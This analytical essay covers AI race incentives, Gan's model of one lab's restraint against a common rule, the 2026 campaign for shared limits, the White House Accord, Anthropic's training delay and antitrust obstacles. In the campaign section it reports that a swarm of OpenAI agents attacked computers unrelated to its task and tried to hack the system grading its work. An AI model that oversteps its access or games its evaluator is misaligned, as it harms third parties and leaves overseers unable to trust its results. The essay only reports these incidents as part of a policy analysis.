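The results didn't support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. The researchers expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was no significant difference. A separate measure of participants' willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

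The clearest other pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so in the previous round. In the two fullest statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the baseline situation, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002).

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant in the full model, which accounted for players' first choices (p = 0.048), and not significant in the model that didn't (p = 0.113). It also depended on the player's own previous choice. The researchers searched for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

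The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because everyone competed under the same rules and no group played without a rival. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, while a careless AI company may mostly endanger other people.

The finding about opponents suggests why a promise that depends on competitors' behavior might encourage either safe or unsafe behavior. Fernández Domingos and Han modeled four simple strategies, with more successful strategies spreading. Two of them respond to the opponent's last choice, one after starting safe and the other after starting unsafe. In their main example, always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was low. The responsive strategy that started unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 60%, and the one that started safe did best at 90%. In the model, then, conditional caution can survive a race if the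 danger to the careless player is large, but the participants chose Unsafe frequently in all three groups.

### One lab's restraint and a common rule

If rivals respond to one another, one company's restraint might achieve something by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much, using an economic model from November 2026. The model covers a "takeoff" period that starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

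In the model, three identical labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power for making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

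Each lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For a lab in the race, it is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate on future income, 0.25%. *κ*, 7.5% a month, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake, one half.

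1. If a common rule slowed all three labs equally, none would lose ground. A month's delay would only have to reduce the danger by *r*, or 0.25%.
2. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the other two labs bear the rest. This triples the hurdle to 0.75%.
3. It would also lose ground in the contest for the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points and brings the hurdle to about 8.3%.

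With these numbers, racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The rule that would be best for the labs as a group cuts that share to 0.06%, extends the time to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. A rule that could delay progress by at most 12 months, which seems more realistic, would lower it only to 47%.

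Gan then let one lab hold back while the other two did whatever was best for them.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab holds back | Chance if a rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One lab's restraint achieved 27% to 30% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve as a common rule. Its rivals slowed down somewhat, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. Their response depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller prize they might speed up after a modest slowdown by the first lab.

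New entrants make the race worse in the baseline version of the model. Two labs would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would devote 95%, the maximum possible, with an 81% chance. Raising every lab's safety spending lowers the risk less than it otherwise would, because the labs respond by going faster. If three labs each spent 25% on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits at the White House in September, but Gan doubts it would slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

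The model also supports a limited argument for openness. If every lab immediately published all its discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace set by the common rule. But open-weight developers usually publish a finished model after a delay and keep at least some of their research private.

These figures illustrate the incentives and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set *κ*, the effect of a head start on a lab's odds, so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. If full-speed development carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule would lower it to about 4%, a smaller gain. If that chance were below about 12%, or the takeoff shorter than about 13 months, the model couldn't reproduce the assumed race.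 The model also treats the labs as identical and doesn't let them change speed along the way, so it can't represent a lab that starts behind and catches up.

The results of Gan's model support Anthropic's claim that one company can't solve the problem by itself. They don't support its stronger claim that a pause could leave the world less safe, since the chance of catastrophe fell whenever one lab held back. But the labs in the model don't learn from one another's safety research, so the model leaves out one of the main losses that Anthropic says a pause would cause.

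## The leading labs' campaign for common rules, July to December 2026

In Gan's model, a limit adopted by one lab alone achieved less than a third of what it achieved as a common rule. From July 2026, senior people at the leading labs began publicly asking for common rules. By early December they had a short agreement signed at the White House and competing ideas about how to limit AI progress, but nothing that could force a competitor to slow down.

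### The calls to slow down

In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI. Until then, companies had mostly written their own thresholds and judged their own test results. A standards body could write shared tests and apply them to newcomers as well as leaders.

The same month, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that automated AI research will advance faster than people's ability to control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing that research. The signatories wanted these tools because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they weren't yet asking anyone to slow down.

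Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety all signed. Their signatures don't appear to have committed their employers to anything. But the list shows that senior staff at competing companies shared the concern, including at Meta, which had only recently moved closer to the leading labs' safety practices.

OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face that summer gave the campaign a concrete example. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within six to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's estimate, but he wasn't just criticising a rival, because his own company,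 Anthropic, had had similar, milder incidents.

The accident was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
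2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. They can learn a great deal from today's models, so extra time has become more useful.

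The other companies' positions were harder to compare. ABC News reports that Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards and said OpenAI needn't wait for a law before acting. Musk also said that development had to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips that most of these companies train on, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict", which doesn't commit Nvidia to a view on pace. A smaller developer such as Cohere, whose models are well behind the frontier, would be exempt from rules that apply only to the most capable models, but its customers might still come to expect an expensive audit.

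### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but is not employed by it. Under Amodei's plan, teams of evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. This goes further than the usual outside test, in which a company hands over a model shortly before release and chooses what else the testers see.

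Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and the bank can't make them leave. An AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can limit their access or end the arrangement. Evaluators would meet King and Lenox's condition that informed outsiders can see a breach, but publicity would be the only penalty they could impose.

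Anthropic let the testing organisation METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have measured this from published models alone, and the finding may have been unwelcome to a company calling for slower progress.

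By December, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI had started its own, much narrower programme in November. As far as is publicly known, Google, Meta and xAI had promised only the outside assessments in the White House agreement, which don't require evaluators to work inside the company.

Amodei's second essay also explains why a rival might copy such a practice. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible in an industry where a few thousand researchers can choose their employer, and the July statement suggests that many of them care about safety. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and *On Dario's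 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters to recruits.

Amodei concedes that a company has more of this pull when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages both a race in safety and a race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The first race does not make up for the second if safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are.

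### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia) joined President Trump in signing a short agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits".

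| Layer | What the company promises | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats, and stop them from entering other systems in unintended ways | Which results count as dangerous |
| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | The team's size and powers |
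| Outside auditor or evaluator | Let an independent party assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, and what they may examine |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors and make sure somebody fixes any problems | Whether the public learns of the findings |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices. The text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time", but it sets no deadline or penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

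The third layer is less strict than it sounds because an outside auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer with modest controls that work could pass and get a better report than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. Responsible Care's codes had the same weakness.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't specify who may act as an auditor or what independence means. A firm could help a developer design its controls and later be paid to approve them. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter requirements, but the Accord does leave both points undefined.

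Even so, the Accord goes further than the 2023 White House commitments did, adding a standing outside check and a defined role for directors. The directors' role could matter. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. With a board committee in place, the staff who check the controls could report their concerns to directors above those executives.

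Two of the six signatories, xAI and Meta, had been followers in safety practice. xAI's signature is more notable because the company had received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index two months earlier. None of the Chinese developers signed, and neither did Mistral, Cohere, Microsoft or Amazon, though Microsoft and Amazon had both signed in 2023. The agreement therefore did not cover the companies most likely to publish the weights of a model as good as the leaders'.

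Amodei called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. If Sacks is right, there is little reason for a law. The signatories' promise to go ahead with the Accord whether or not a law requires it can support either Amodei's view or Sacks's.

The government's second voluntary arrangement was a framework for reviewing frontier models, which supported an executive order of 2 June. The government kept the text confidential. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Secrecy is a particular problem for a norm meant to spread, because newcomers can't follow a procedure they haven't seen.

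### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

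Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. The company introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The wait gives the company time to notice a fault before the model can pass it on.

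Appendix A of Anthropic's policy requires a delay only if the company has a clear lead or all its relevant rivals are careful, so it did not obviously require this one. Anthropic acted alone in November, though it had argued in February against pausing alone. The two positions are compatible if a six-week delay is short enough for Anthropic to stay near the front. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

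It is uncertain how much the delay slowed Anthropic. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. However, the transfer of staff may have a lasting effect, unlike the delay itself.

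Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Many things move a newly listed share, so this doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But the delay would have been a stronger signal if it had visibly hurt the company.

No competitor had announced a matching delay by 5 December, but five days is too short a time to conclude much from that. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn because it fell short in alignment tests, and released a successor in November. Anthropic's delay, by contrast, started before the company knew of any fault in its model, so a rival under commercial pressure has less reason to copy it.

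### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want frontier labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A lab would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it far exceeded their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

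Anthropic had slowed its own work although there was no common limit. OpenAI had proposed such a limit but had not announced a slowdown.

A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limits could rest partly on perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, then

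perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* )

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for models.

The measure has practical advantages. It is a single number, and a lab can calculate it during pretraining, before the model becomes a product. A limit based on it could therefore stop a dangerous model early.

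On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

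This is a serious objection to a rule meant to bind followers. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn an existing language model into R1, so a developer could comply with a perplexity limit and still catch up in the abilities that matter. The objection also applies to Anthropic's delay, which postponed pretraining but not reinforcement learning on the company's existing models.

The dispute was still fairly constructive. Kaplan and Pachocki had both signed the July statement, and each company was now discussing the other's numbers in public. But each lab knows how its own models score, so it will probably see faults more easily in a measure that would restrict it more than its competitors.

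### Do the leaders want rules that burden their rivals?

Critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before this campaign began. In October 2025 Sacks wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The AI scientist Yann LeCun made a similar charge the following month, saying alarming studies were a way to get open models regulated out of existence. Amodei mentions the accusation in the September essay and treats it as a drawback of having supported regulation.

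The critics can cite Amodei's September essay, in which he argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement that slows everyone equally also preserves their ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. Amodei also supports export controls on chips, which directly raise costs for the Chinese labs that are behind. Any compulsory audit is a fixed cost, and Desai warns that smaller firms might be unable to afford the process at all.

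The details of Anthropic's proposals fit the accusation less well. The Decoder reports that a legislative framework Anthropic published in June would place duties only on developers of models above certain thresholds. Those developers would have to publish a safety framework and regular risk reports, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop a company from choosing a lenient one. Such a system would have filled the gap Desai found in the Accord, but Anthropic signed the Accord without one. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier.

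However, the exemption may shrink. Anthropic wants to replace thresholds based on computing power with ones based on capability, because dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. This makes sense for safety, since a computing threshold misses a model like R1. It would also extend the leaders' costs to the low-cost developers that compete with them. Because the same clause can serve both purposes, it isn't possible to infer the motive from its wording alone.

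Lobbying budgets don't help much either. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI about $1.8 million, Anthropic about $0.7 million and Cohere about $0.2 million. Those totals predate the campaign and cover every issue each company lobbied on, which for Meta included privacy and child safety.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic wanted weaker rules than it asked for in public. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under consideration. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and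 promised to rewrite it.

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more than the October draft did. His second essay calls for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for power to block the training or release of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. It would let states go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Amodei may have changed position under criticism, or the October draft may have been an opening offer that Anthropic thought could pass. Unlike the November essay, the draft resembles the case Lutz and colleagues modelled, in which a firm known for quality prefers a low legal minimum.

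Self-interest and concern for safety can lead a company to support the same rule, so the useful evidence comes from cases where they would lead to different choices:

- **Rules that cost the leader most.** A limit on AI that improves itself would probably bind the most advanced labs first. Amodei supports one, which counts in favour of sincerity unless the final version exempts the methods Anthropic relies on.
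- **Protection from lawsuits.** A company that mainly wanted an advantage would try to trade new rules for immunity. Amodei rejects that trade in the November essay, and the bill that Anthropic eventually supports will show whether the company does.
- **Private drafts.** Staff in Congress can compare what a company asks for in a meeting with what it asks for in an essay. In October the two differed.
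- **Changes of position in the market.** Amodei called for regulation in Senate testimony in July 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI. If Anthropic fell behind again and kept asking for the same rules, that would be stronger evidence.
- **Help for those who would struggle to comply.** Free tests or subsidised evaluators would reduce the danger without burdening small firms, so a leader that opposed them would look self-interested.

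On this evidence, concern for safety probably explains a good part of Anthropic's campaign, and commercial interest has probably shaped some of its details. There is less evidence about OpenAI's motives because its proposed limits still had no numbers in early December. Salop and colleagues observed of earlier industries that a rule may be worth having even if its backers profit from it.

### Why competitors can't simply agree

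The labs could have avoided much of this suspicion by making an agreement among themselves instead of asking for a law, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when competitors agree to limit what they produce. A pact by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google not to train a more capable model before a certain date would look a lot like such an agreement.

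A safety motive is a weak antitrust defence. A professional society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Trump's signature on the Accord wouldn't protect the companies either. In 1940 the court held that officials' tacit approval didn't give oil companies immunity for their scheme, because Congress hadn't authorised it.

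The risk varies a good deal with what companies do together:

| Action | Example from 2026 | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| One company decides alone to slow down | Anthropic's training delay | Low |
| Companies jointly ask for a law | Support for compulsory DNA screening | Low, even if the law would hurt competitors |
| Companies discuss safety practices | The meetings promised in the Accord | Usually low, but higher if they discuss release dates or prices |
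| Companies agree to cap capability or speed | OpenAI's proposed limits | High without an exemption |

The law therefore allows a lab to hold back alone but makes it risky for labs to agree on a common limit, which is more effective in Gan's model. It also pushes labs towards lobbying, which exposes them to accusations of regulatory capture.

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could solve the problem with an antitrust exemption for safety agreements, but had not passed one by early December. Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption, which is true of its own safeguards but not of the shared limits it proposed two months later.

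An exemption would let a few companies decide together how fast the industry may move. They could slow down for commercial reasons as easily as for safety, so a government agency would have to approve and supervise their agreements. The agreements also wouldn't bind developers who didn't take part. Amodei puts the Chinese companies six to 12 months behind the American ones, and a long enough slowdown among the leaders would let the Chinese companies catch up unless Washington and Beijing also agreed on a limit.
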